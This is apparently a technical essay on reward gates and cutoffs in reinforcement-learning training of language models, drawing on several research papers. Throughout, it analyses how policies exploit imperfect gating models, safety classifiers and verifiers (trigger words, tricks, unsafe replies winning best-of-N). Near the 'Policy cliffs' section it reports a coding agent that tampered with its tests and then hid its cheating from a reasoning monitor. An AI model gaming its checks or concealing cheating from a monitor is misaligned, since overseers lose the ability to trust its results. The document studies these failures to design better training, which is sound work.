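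Suppose a safety classifier is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the replies it scores at 0.7 are safe, and so on for every score. If a policy's replies score close to a cutoff of 0.5, about half of them are unsafe. If they score close to a cutoff of 0.95, about 5% are unsafe. A small scoring error can flip the decision at either cutoff, but nearly all replies that score around 0.95 are safe, so most wrong decisions there reject a safe reply.

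Hugging the cutoff is therefore most harmful when the cutoff coincides with the decision boundary. But calibration depends on the replies as well as the classifier, so a classifier that is calibrated on ordinary replies may not be calibrated on replies that training has selected for their high scores.

### Why passing outputs are overrated

The running example can show how large this effect is. The starting model's gating scores again have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cutoff is 0.5. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an unrelated error that averages zero. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.08 and the error has one of 0.06, which together give the scores' standard deviation of 0.1. An output is good enough if its true quality is at least 0.5. The gating model is fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality.

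Out of 100,000 outputs from the starting model, 2,275 pass:

| Gating score | Outputs | False acceptances | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 1,654 | 1,466 | 89% |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 486 | 347 | 71% |
| Above 0.60 | 135 | 57 | 42% |
| All passing outputs | 2,275 | 1,870 | 82% |

Most passing outputs are false acceptances because good outputs are rare. Only 621 of the 100,000 outputs are good enough, while many thousands fall a little short, and some of those pass because the gating model scores them too high. The passing outputs have an average score of 0.54 but an average true quality of 0.45. Errors average zero over all outputs but +0.085 over those that pass.

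For an output with score $s$, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.048 and a mean of

$$0.3 + 0.64\,(s - 0.3)$$

The factor 0.64 is the share of score variance that comes from quality. An output that scores exactly 0.5 has an expected quality of 0.428, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the threshold, so it has a 93% chance of being a false acceptance. At a score of 0.7, the chance is 12%.

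Engineers face the same problem when they inspect parts with imperfect instruments. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to such decisions, separates the limit on an item's true value from the limit on its measured value. If the inspector knows little about the item beforehand, an item measured exactly at the true limit has a 50% chance of being unacceptable. A common remedy is a guard band, which tightens the measured limit by two standard deviations of the measurement error, so that the chance of a false acceptance is at most 2.3%.

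In the running example, a guard band of that width would put the cutoff at 0.62. An output that just reached it would still have a 46% chance of being a false acceptance, because here most of the policy's outputs are known to be poor. The guide's general method can account for that knowledge, but the simple rule of two standard deviations does not.

Training with the earlier KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) raises the pass rate to 99.8% without changing the mix of passing outputs, so the share of outputs that are good enough rises from 0.6% to only 18%. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think training had almost completely succeeded.

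### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

That calculation assumes that the gating model always gives the same reply the same score, so a reply it scores too high is scored too high every time. If the model instead made a new random error each time, no reply would reliably score too high, and the policy could raise its expected reward only by improving true quality. With errors of the same size and the same KL penalty, 84% of the best policy's outputs would be good enough, compared with 18% when the errors are fixed.

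In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw a similar contrast from 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards for language models. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stop progress or make the policy collapse. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions still reached 72.0% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

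In a different experiment from the survey, the checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained the trigger word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. These checkers gave only a pass or a fail, so the policy had no margin to reduce and could find a checker's mistakes without approaching a cutoff.

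Training can also spread mistakes that were already present. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained to write programs with tests that accept some wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Training changed how common these programs were among the accepted ones, but not what was wrong with them. The run with the faulty tests ended with 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the comparison run, but the two runs' results on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points, which could be chance.

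A gating model's accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore mislead even if the test is fair. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, and Gupta and Joshi note that no one has directly measured how often policies produce exploitable errors as training proceeds.

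### Rewarding distance from the boundary

One possible remedy is to reward outputs for being far from the cutoff. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) proposes this for a language model whose replies pass through a safety filter before users see them. A classifier estimates the probability $t$ that a reply is unsafe, and the filter replaces the reply with a refusal if $t$ reaches a cutoff. In the terms used so far, the gating score is $1-t$.

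Their theorem says that such a system is at its worst exactly at the cutoff. Let $U_0(t)$ be the average value of showing a reply with score $t$, and $U_1(t)$ the average value of blocking it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Showing a reply never becomes more valuable as $t$ rises.
- Blocking a reply never becomes less valuable as $t$ rises.
- The cutoff $\tau$ is optimal, so $U_0(\tau) = U_1(\tau)$.

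If $t$ is below the cutoff, then $U_0(t) \ge U_0(\tau) = U_1(\tau) \ge U_1(t)$, so showing the reply is the right choice, and the result is at least as good as at the cutoff. Above the cutoff, the same argument applies to blocking. The assumption about blocking holds if, among other conditions, replies with higher $t$ are more likely to be unsafe.

"At least as good" includes cases with no improvement. Suppose showing a safe reply is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and a refusal is worth 0. With a calibrated classifier, the best cutoff is 0.5. A reply with $t = 0.1$ is then worth 0.8 on average, but one with $t = 0.9$ is refused, so it is worth 0, the same as a reply at the cutoff. Making a doubtful reply clearly unsafe therefore gains nothing unless blocking a safe reply is worse than blocking an unsafe one.

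If blocking a safe reply earns −1 instead of 0, the best cutoff moves to two thirds. A reward for distance from 0.5 would then push replies that score between 0.5 and two thirds towards the new cutoff, which is the worst point.

The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes which replies get each score. If training favours replies that the classifier misjudges, a given score no longer indicates the same expected quality. In the worked example, the expected quality of an output scoring 0.7 depended on the policy's other outputs.

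### What Boundary Guidance achieved

The method based on this theorem, Boundary Guidance, trains the model with the reward

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where $u$ is a separate reward model's score for usefulness. The second term is largest when the classifier is confident in either direction. There is no gate in this reward, although the filter operates when the model is in use.

Ball and Haupt trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Gemma 2 model using GRPO, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. The 7,880 training prompts were made up of 4,000 jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. They then ran the trained models' replies through the filter and had GPT-4.1 rate the results from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked reply got the lowest rating on both scales.

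Each cell shows helpfulness, then harmfulness:

| Model | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Classifier term only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.26, 0.17 | 1.40, 0.01 | 2.38, 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.75, 0.03 | 2.76, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.67, 0.01 | 2.65, 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.71, 0.03 | 2.80, 0.05 | 2.79, 0.05 |

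Boundary Guidance made all four models less harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04 with no significant change in helpfulness. But training on the usefulness score alone (last column) did about as well on that model, and better on the smallest one. Only Gemma 2 became clearly safer with the boundary term than without it. The boundary term can't exceed 0.5, and Ball and Haupt did not rescale the reward model's scores, so differences in usefulness may have outweighed it.

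The classifier-only reward tests the boundary idea more directly. It reduced harmfulness in every model, and the three larger models stayed about as helpful as before. But the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is clearly safe, so the boundary term rewards it as highly as a good answer.

The results also depend on the classifier. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B on the classifier term from ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller model, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With a classifier of 125 million parameters, helpfulness fell from 3.02 to 2.71. Harmfulness fell to 0.11 and 0.14 respectively, compared with 0.03 for Llama Guard 2.

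Other results weaken the case further. Training with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, produced no significant change. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the rater, its ratings showed that helpfulness had fallen in all the classifier-only models except the largest. Ball and Haupt also ran each training setup only once, so the significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

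One variant was meant to make bad replies easier to block. If the classifier rated the prompt as unsafe, the reward rose with the reply's probability of being unsafe. The filter then blocked 360 of Qwen2.5-7B's replies instead of 88, but harmfulness rose from 0.19 to 0.29, because the filter still missed some of the replies that training had made more explicit.

### Whether policies crowd the boundary

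Ball and Haupt argue that training a model to avoid a filter pushes its replies towards the decision boundary, but they assume this rather than measure it. They report the share of replies with $t$ outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, but only before training and after Boundary Guidance. On jailbreak prompts, that share rose from 87% to 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. Testing their claim would require a third model, trained only to get past the filter.

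There was also little crowding to remove, since even on jailbreak prompts at least 80% of each untrained model's replies already scored outside the middle range. A classifier that gives mostly extreme scores leaves few replies near the boundary, so a policy might pass by jumping from one extreme to the other instead of stopping just past 0.5.

Adding the boundary term to a training gate could also create a new problem by pushing policies away from the cutoff. In the running example, adding $|s - 0.5|$ to the veto's reward would lower a failing policy's scores further, because lower scores are further from 0.5. The gate's reach would shrink from 0.27 to about 0.17. Above the cutoff, an extra unit of score would gain 1 and lose only 0.1, so the policy would keep raising its scores.

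A developer could avoid the downward push by rewarding distance only on the passing side. Like the margin that a soft gate creates, this protects against small scoring errors. It doesn't protect against large ones, and it rewards the policy for finding outputs that the gating model greatly overrates. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, their method may produce more of it.

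### When the highest reward goes to a false acceptance

The gated reward can also cause false acceptances to spread. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that samples $N$ replies to a prompt, discards those that fail a safety check and returns the remaining reply with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when that reply is unsafe. The check's mistakes determine how many unsafe replies remain, and the reward then determines how often one of them is returned.

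For any reward level $v$, let $A$ be the chance that a single sampled reply is safe, passes the check and has a reward above $v$. Let $B$ be the same chance for unsafe replies that pass. The system is certain to return an unsafe reply if no safe one exceeds $v$ and at least one unsafe one does, so the probability of safety hacking is at least

$$(1-A)^N - (1-A-B)^N$$

Suppose no safe reply can score above some reward level, but 1% of samples are false acceptances that do score above it. The probability that the highest-reward sample is a false acceptance is then at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. More generally, this probability approaches 1 as $N$ grows if false acceptances are sufficiently more common than safe replies at the highest rewards.

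Good average accuracy does not prevent safety hacking. In one of the paper's constructions, there are only two possible replies, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe reply appears with a small probability $\varepsilon$, passes the safety check and has a slightly higher estimated reward than the safe one. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so do the average errors of the safety model and the reward model, but the system still returns the unsafe reply whenever it is among the samples. If the unsafe reply appears on average once in 1,000 samples, drawing about 3,000 samples gives a 95% chance of safety hacking.

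Wachi and colleagues tested a real system on 714 adversarial prompts, sampling up to 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3 accepted replies using a cutoff of 0.95, far from its decision boundary, and a second classifier labeled the accepted replies as safe or unsafe. With one reply sampled per prompt, 9.1% of accepted replies were labeled unsafe. If Llama Guard's scores had been calibrated on these prompts, the share would have been at most 5%. Either Llama Guard often gave high safety scores to unsafe replies, or the two classifiers applied different definitions of unsafe.

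With 256 samples, the unsafe share rose to 13.4%. In most of these cases, a safe reply was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. Every accepted reply was unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. When Wachi and colleagues replaced the reward model but kept the same replies and safety decisions, the unsafe share at 256 samples was 6.8%, lower than with one sample. Choosing the reply with the highest reward therefore favours false acceptances only when they tend to have the highest rewards, which is plausible when unsafe detail makes an answer look more helpful.

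The analysis covers selection from a fixed model, but a veto creates a similar preference in reinforcement learning. Training with a KL penalty multiplies a passing output's weight by $e^{h/\beta}$, which grows with its gated reward $h$. Suppose 5% of a starting model's passing outputs are false acceptances, and their gated reward is 0.2 higher than the others'. Training raises their share to 28% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 74% at $\beta = 0.05$. The calculation does not include the margin by which an output passes, so a false acceptance that scores 0.99 spreads as easily as one that scores 0.51.

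Staying close to the starting distribution limits this growth. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on the unsafe share that doesn't depend on the number of samples, for any selection rule close enough to choosing a passing reply at random. Such a rule still returns some unsafe replies, because some pass the check. It can also return them more often than a rule that picks the reply with the highest reward. With the second reward model, their cautious rule returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the highest-reward rule.

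## How moving the cutoff changes where exploitation goes

A gate's cutoff affects which part of the reward a policy gains most by exploiting. If nearly every output passes, the policy gains most by inflating the gated reward. Raising the cutoff makes passing harder, so the policy gains more by fooling the gating model. If the cutoff is so high that nothing passes, a veto provides no learning signal.

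### One gate at three cutoffs

*OPERA* (2026) tests the same gate at three cutoffs. It trains a model to find a described object in a video. The model draws a box around the object in one frame, and another program traces the object through the rest of the video. The gating score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The box accounts for 80% of the reward. Correct formatting accounts for the other 20% and counts whether or not the box passes.

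| Cutoff | Training reward | Accuracy of the traced object (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.9 |
| 0.3 | Reached about 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | Rose from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | About 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps | 21.0 |

A box that contains the whole object can be up to 3.3 times the object's size and still pass at a cutoff of 0.3, but only 1.4 times at 0.7. The paper attributes the poor result at 0.3 to oversized boxes. At 0.7, the early reward was 0.20, which a model would earn for formatting alone, so almost no boxes can have passed.

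Oversized boxes don't fully explain the result at 0.3. Any box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the policy trained at 0.5 would have earned at least 0.80 under the lower cutoff. The policy trained at 0.3 earned only 0.75, so training had not found the best policy for that cutoff.

Training with either of the other cutoffs also left the model worse than before, which a lack of signal alone would not do. At 0.7, most groups of outputs probably differed only in formatting, and when the gate is closed, GRPO magnifies small differences in the rewards outside it. The paper reports only one result per cutoff, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

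The exact value of some thresholds matters much less. *GD²PO* (2026) uses a threshold to discard sampled outputs on which several rewards conflict, which changes which outputs the policy learns from but not the rewards those outputs receive. A threshold of 0.5 worked best, but the method beat its predecessor, GDPO, at every threshold tested.

### Honest work or a trick

A simple model shows why a stricter gate isn't always safer. Passing the gate earns a reward of 1. Honest work can reach any gating score $s$ up to 1 but subtracts $0.5s$ from the return, and its true quality equals its score. A trick that exploits the gating model can reach any score up to 0.8 and always subtracts 0.3, but its output is worthless.

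An honest policy does just enough to pass, so its net reward is $1 - 0.5\tau$. The trick's net reward is 0.7 whenever it passes.

| Cutoff | Net reward, honest work | Net reward, trick | Best policy | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.800 | 0.70 | Honest | 0.40 |
| 0.59 | 0.705 | 0.70 | Honest | 0.59 |
| 0.61 | 0.695 | 0.70 | Trick | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.70 | Trick | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.595 | −0.30 | Honest | 0.81 |
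| 1.00 | 0.500 | −0.30 | Honest | 1.00 |

Honest work takes less effort than the trick up to a cutoff of 0.6. From 0.6 to 0.8, the trick takes less effort and still passes, and above 0.8 only honest work passes. A developer who raises the cutoff from 0.59 to 0.61 for extra safety therefore gets worthless outputs, and would still get them at 0.75.

When the cutoff is above 0.8, honest work is the best policy only if the reward for passing is large enough. If that reward were 0.4, it would not make up for the effort of honest work, and the best policy would be to fail with as little effort as possible.

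The cutoff at which the trick becomes the better choice also depends on reliability. If honest work passes 90% of the time and the trick always passes, that cutoff is 0.4 instead of 0.6. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a proof that when two strategies earn equal reward, GRPO converges on the more reliable one. It also cites a method that uses the direction of GRPO's push at the start of training to predict whether an audit will suppress reward hacking. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. A developer could check each proposed cutoff in a similar way, by comparing the rewards of honest and exploitative outputs from the starting model.

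### Policy cliffs

At a cutoff of exactly 0.6, honest work and the trick both have a net reward of 0.70. Lowering the trick's cost from 0.300 to 0.299 would make the trick the only best choice, although the highest possible net reward would rise by just 0.001. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the best policy can jump like this wherever several actions tie for best.

Xu's theorems compare how action values and the best policy respond to a change in reward. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no action's optimal value changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The best policy also changes continuously if every state has a single best action under the original reward and all rewards close to it. But if a state has several tied best actions, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch a deterministic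 policy from one to another. A policy that chooses evenly among $m$ tied actions also jumps, moving $(m-1)/m$ of its probability to the newly favoured action.

The proof raises the value of one tied action by $\varepsilon$ and leaves the others unchanged. It then derives a reward function that produces those values and shows that this function differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma)$.

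Without a tie, small enough changes to the rewards don't change which option is better. At a cutoff of 0.5, honest work has a net reward of 0.75 and the trick has 0.70, so changing each by less than 0.025 can't reverse their order. Moving the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.81 changes the rule only slightly but lowers the trick's net reward by a full point, so the switch at 0.8 isn't a policy cliff in this sense either.

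Gates make ties more common because, as Xu notes, pass/fail rewards give many different outputs the same value. When a veto gates a constant reward, all passing outputs tie, so a tiny length penalty or formatting bonus can determine which of them the policy produces.

The evidence from trained models is weaker than the theorem. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model twice, with only a slight change to one of three reward models, and the two versions' results on safety and human-values benchmarks differed widely. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from training also changed the results considerably. But these comparisons are between single runs, which can diverge by chance.

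Xu also reviews an experiment by Baker and colleagues on a coding agent that cheated by tampering with its tests. The researchers changed the reward to penalize the agent when a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. The agent then passed more tests honestly, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating. The experiment shows that a stricter reward can shift exploitation from the tests to the monitor, but it doesn't show that a tiny change can cause a jump, because the size of this reward change is unknown.

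### What entropy regularization does

Entropy regularization adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, which removes the cliff. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}/\alpha}$. Xu proves that a reward change of at most $\varepsilon$ then moves at most $\varepsilon/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$ of the policy's probability. In the honest-or-trick model, with each option counted as a single action, the share of honest work is:

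| Cutoff | No bonus | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 99% | 62% |
| 0.59 | 100% | 62% | 51% |
| 0.61 | 0% | 38% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.7% | 38% |

The bonus makes the change gradual but doesn't make the policy do honest work more often overall. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a cutoff of 0.5, the policy uses the trick 38% of the time even though honest work earns a higher reward.

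A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect, but it also favours what the starting model already does. Suppose the starting model produces passing honest replies 1,000 times as often as the trick. At a cutoff of 0.8, where the trick's advantage is greatest, it makes up 0.3% of the trained policy's passing replies with $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% with $\beta = 0.01$.

### The best cutoff for an accurate score

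If higher scores always meant better outputs, each prompt would have one best cutoff. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) find it with a Stackelberg game, in which the developer moves first and the model responds. The developer chooses a reward between 0 and a limit $B$ for every possible reply. The model then adopts the policy that maximises this reward minus a KL penalty. The developer aims to maximise the policy's average utility $u$, the true value of its replies to the user.

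The best reward turns out to be a hard gate. It pays $B$ for replies with a utility above the cutoff $m$ and nothing for replies below it. The cutoff equals the average utility of the policy trained against it:

$$m = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_m}[u(y)]$$

This follows from the effect of paying slightly more for a single reply $y$. Per unit of extra reward, the policy's average utility changes by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(y)\,\big(u(y) - \text{average utility}\big)$$

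Increasing the reward for a reply therefore helps if the reply is better than average and hurts if it is worse. The best reward function gives the maximum reward to better-than-average replies and the minimum to worse-than-average ones.

In the paper's example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and $\beta = 1$. If these values are used directly as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises to 23% and the average utility is 1.23. A gate that instead assigns them rewards of 0 and 3 raises the neutral answer's share to 69% and the average utility to 1.69. The cutoff is also 1.69, which correctly falls between the two answers' values.

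This example shows the benefit of a larger reward, not of a well-placed cutoff. With two answers, only the difference between their rewards matters, so a gate that assigned rewards of 0 and 1 would also give 1.23.

In the running example, the starting model's scores again have a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1, with $B = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and no penalty for higher scores. If the score equals true quality, using it directly as the reward raises average quality to 0.40. The table shows how the cutoff affects the results when a gate is used instead. The last two columns assume that one in 10,000 of the starting model's outputs uses a trick that scores 0.8 but has a quality of zero.

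| Cutoff | Pass rate, no trick | Average quality, no trick | Share of outputs using the trick | Average quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.54 | 0.4% | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 97% | 0.62 | 7% | 0.58 |
| 0.626 | 92% | 0.63 | 14% | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 0.47 | 56% | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.30 | 69% | 0.10 |

Without the trick, the best cutoff is 0.626, which equals the average quality it produces. At higher cutoffs, so few of the starting model's outputs pass that the KL penalty keeps many of the policy's outputs below the cutoff. Passing outputs average 0.65, only slightly above the best cutoff, but this threshold hugging isn't a fault, because no other reward function with values between 0 and 1 gives a higher average quality.

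The trick lowers the best cutoff to about 0.58, because honest passes become rarer as the cutoff rises while the trick stays equally common up to 0.8. At a cutoff of 0.7, the trained policy is worse than the starting model. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the score is the true utility.

### Finding the cutoff in practice

Wang and colleagues estimate the cutoff from replies sampled from the starting model, by solving

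$$\sum_i w_i\,(u_i - m) = 0$$

where the weight $w_i$ is 1 for replies below $m$ and $e^{B/\beta}$ for the rest. The left side always falls as $m$ rises, so bisection can find the solution. It starts with a range that contains the answer, checks the sign at the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the answer and repeats.

The estimate can't exceed the utility of the best sampled reply. With ten samples, as in the main experiments, the cutoff in the running example would typically be about 0.45 instead of 0.626.

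The experiments mostly use a soft gate, $B \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\alpha(u-m))$, where $\alpha$ is now the steepness. The paper's reasons are that a hard gate can react sharply to tiny score changes and gives many different replies the same reward. In tests, making the gate steeper helped when $B$ was small but eventually hurt when $B$ was large.

Wang and colleagues applied the gate while a fixed model generated text, rather than during training. Their main method, ARGS, uses a reward model to help choose each token. The table shows average reward-model scores for two language models on two sets of prompts.

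| Model and prompts | No steering | Ordinary reward | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

One comparison changed only the cutoff's position. With the second row's model and prompts, a soft gate reached 3.30 when centred on the average sampled score and 3.40 when centred on the calculated cutoff. With another steering method, the scores were 3.18 and 3.37 respectively.

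These scores come from the reward model that guided the writing. Under a different reward model, the gate still beat the ordinary reward in all three tests, though in one the score was only slightly higher (−4.52 versus −4.58). GPT-4 rated the gated replies better than or equal to the ordinary ones in 67% of comparisons. Random noise in the reward made little difference. The experiments did not include a deliberate loophole in the score or any reinforcement learning, so they don't show how the method would handle a trick that training can reinforce.

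### Choosing a cutoff from precision and recall

Developers can also choose a cutoff from a labelled test set, as Meta did for Llama 2. But a gate can have high precision and recall on a fixed set and still fail in training. In the previous section's example of an imperfect gating model, a cutoff of 0.5 rejects 98.1% of the starting model's bad outputs, and 99.8% of the outputs it rejects are bad, but so are 82% of the outputs that pass.

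A more useful figure is the share of the policy's own passing outputs that are good. Raising the cutoff improves it, but leaves fewer passes to learn from:

| Cutoff | Passing outputs that are good | Pass rate before training | Groups of eight with no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% | 2.3% | 83% |
| 0.55 | 35% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 58% | 0.14% | 99% |

A test set also can't reveal a trick that none of its examples use, so developers need to label new outputs during training and recalculate these figures.

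### Moving the cutoff during training

Raising the cutoff as the policy improves keeps some outputs passing, but it can also move the cutoff through a range where cheating is the better strategy. In the honest-or-trick model, raising the cutoff gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 crosses the range from 0.6 to 0.8, where the trick is the better choice. If the policy samples the trick there, training can reinforce it. Honest work becomes best again above 0.8, but a policy that has learned to use only the trick will then fail every time and get no training signal from a veto.

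Lowering the cutoff again may not restore honest work. *Honesty Is a Race* notes that GRPO lowers the probability of correct actions it doesn't sample, so the policy may rarely try honest work by the time the cutoff is lowered. Returning to an earlier saved version of the policy would be safer.

Raising the cutoff past the range that encourages exploitation can stall learning. If the scores of honest outputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, only 0.6% of them pass a cutoff of 0.85.

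A developer could also keep the cutoff at the policy's current average score, so that about half its outputs always pass. But the cutoff would then rise with that average. In the running example, the gate's pull would stay at 3.99, far above the cost of 0.1, so the policy would keep raising its scores by any available means. Setting a maximum for the cutoff would prevent this.

Economic theory offers one argument for a constant test. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a principal who tests an agent during a probation period, when a bad agent can pay to fake the evidence. A principal who can commit to a plan in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain whether the agent is good or bad. This argument doesn't transfer directly to training, because the agent in the paper anticipates future tests, whereas an ordinary policy update responds only to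 the current reward.

### Random cutoffs

A random cutoff gives a policy no single score to aim for. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) shows why some randomness can help when people can cheat on a test. In its model, a regulator wants to approve only products that meet a true standard, but a manufacturer can falsify the test result at a cost that grows with the size of the falsification. The main example is the defeat device, which lowers a car's emissions only during testing.

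The best test has a passing score above the true standard. When results are fairly easy to falsify, it also sometimes passes products below the standard, which gives their makers less reason to cheat.

For example, suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true standard is 0.5. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and each unit of falsification costs 1.5. With a fixed cutoff of 1, falsifying is worthwhile for every product with a quality of at least one third, so a quarter of the approved products are bad. The best test instead approves a product that scores $s$ with probability

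$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - 1.5(1-s)\big)$$

A product of quality 0.4 then has a 10% chance of approval without cheating. Faking a score of 1 would guarantee approval but cost 0.9, so the manufacturer's expected gain is 0.1 either way. If makers of bad products don't cheat when it gains them nothing, only 4% of approved products are bad. Makers of good products do falsify their scores up to 1, so all good products pass. The regulator could get the same probabilities by drawing each test's cutoff uniformly at random between one third and 1.

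If falsifying costs at least 2 per unit in this example, a fixed cutoff works perfectly. At a cost of 4 per unit, the cutoff would be 0.75, which a product of quality 0.5 can just reach at a total cost of 1. If falsifying is free, no test in the model provides any information.

In training, a random cutoff has the same average effect as a soft gate. A regulator has to approve or reject a product, but a model developer can give an output 10% of the reward instead of giving it the full reward 10% of the time, which produces the same expected gradient with less noise. The economic argument therefore supports a particular slope for the gate. To discourage cheating, the reward for each extra unit of score should be no more than the effort needed to fake it, but to encourage improvement it should be more than the effort needed to earn it honestly. Both conditions can hold only if faking takes more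 effort than honest work.

The trick in the honest-or-trick model doesn't fit Perez-Richet and Skreta's assumptions, because the amount it subtracts from the reward doesn't grow with the size of the deception. A random cutoff can still help against it. If the cutoff is drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1, the trick passes half the time and has an average net reward of 0.2, while honest work with a score of 1 has a net reward of 0.5. The trick would be better only if it scored above 0.92. A fixed cutoff of 1 would also stop the trick from passing, but it would give almost no signal to a policy whose outputs score around 0.7.

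Little direct evidence exists on random cutoffs in language-model training. The closest is the experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey where a policy ignored a trigger that worked only half the time. In theory, randomness doesn't always help, and *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that it has no value in a model where an agent can also take hidden action to affect the results. If a policy learns a trick that lets it reach any score without giving anything up, neither a fixed nor a random cutoff will stop it, and the developer has to improve the gating model.
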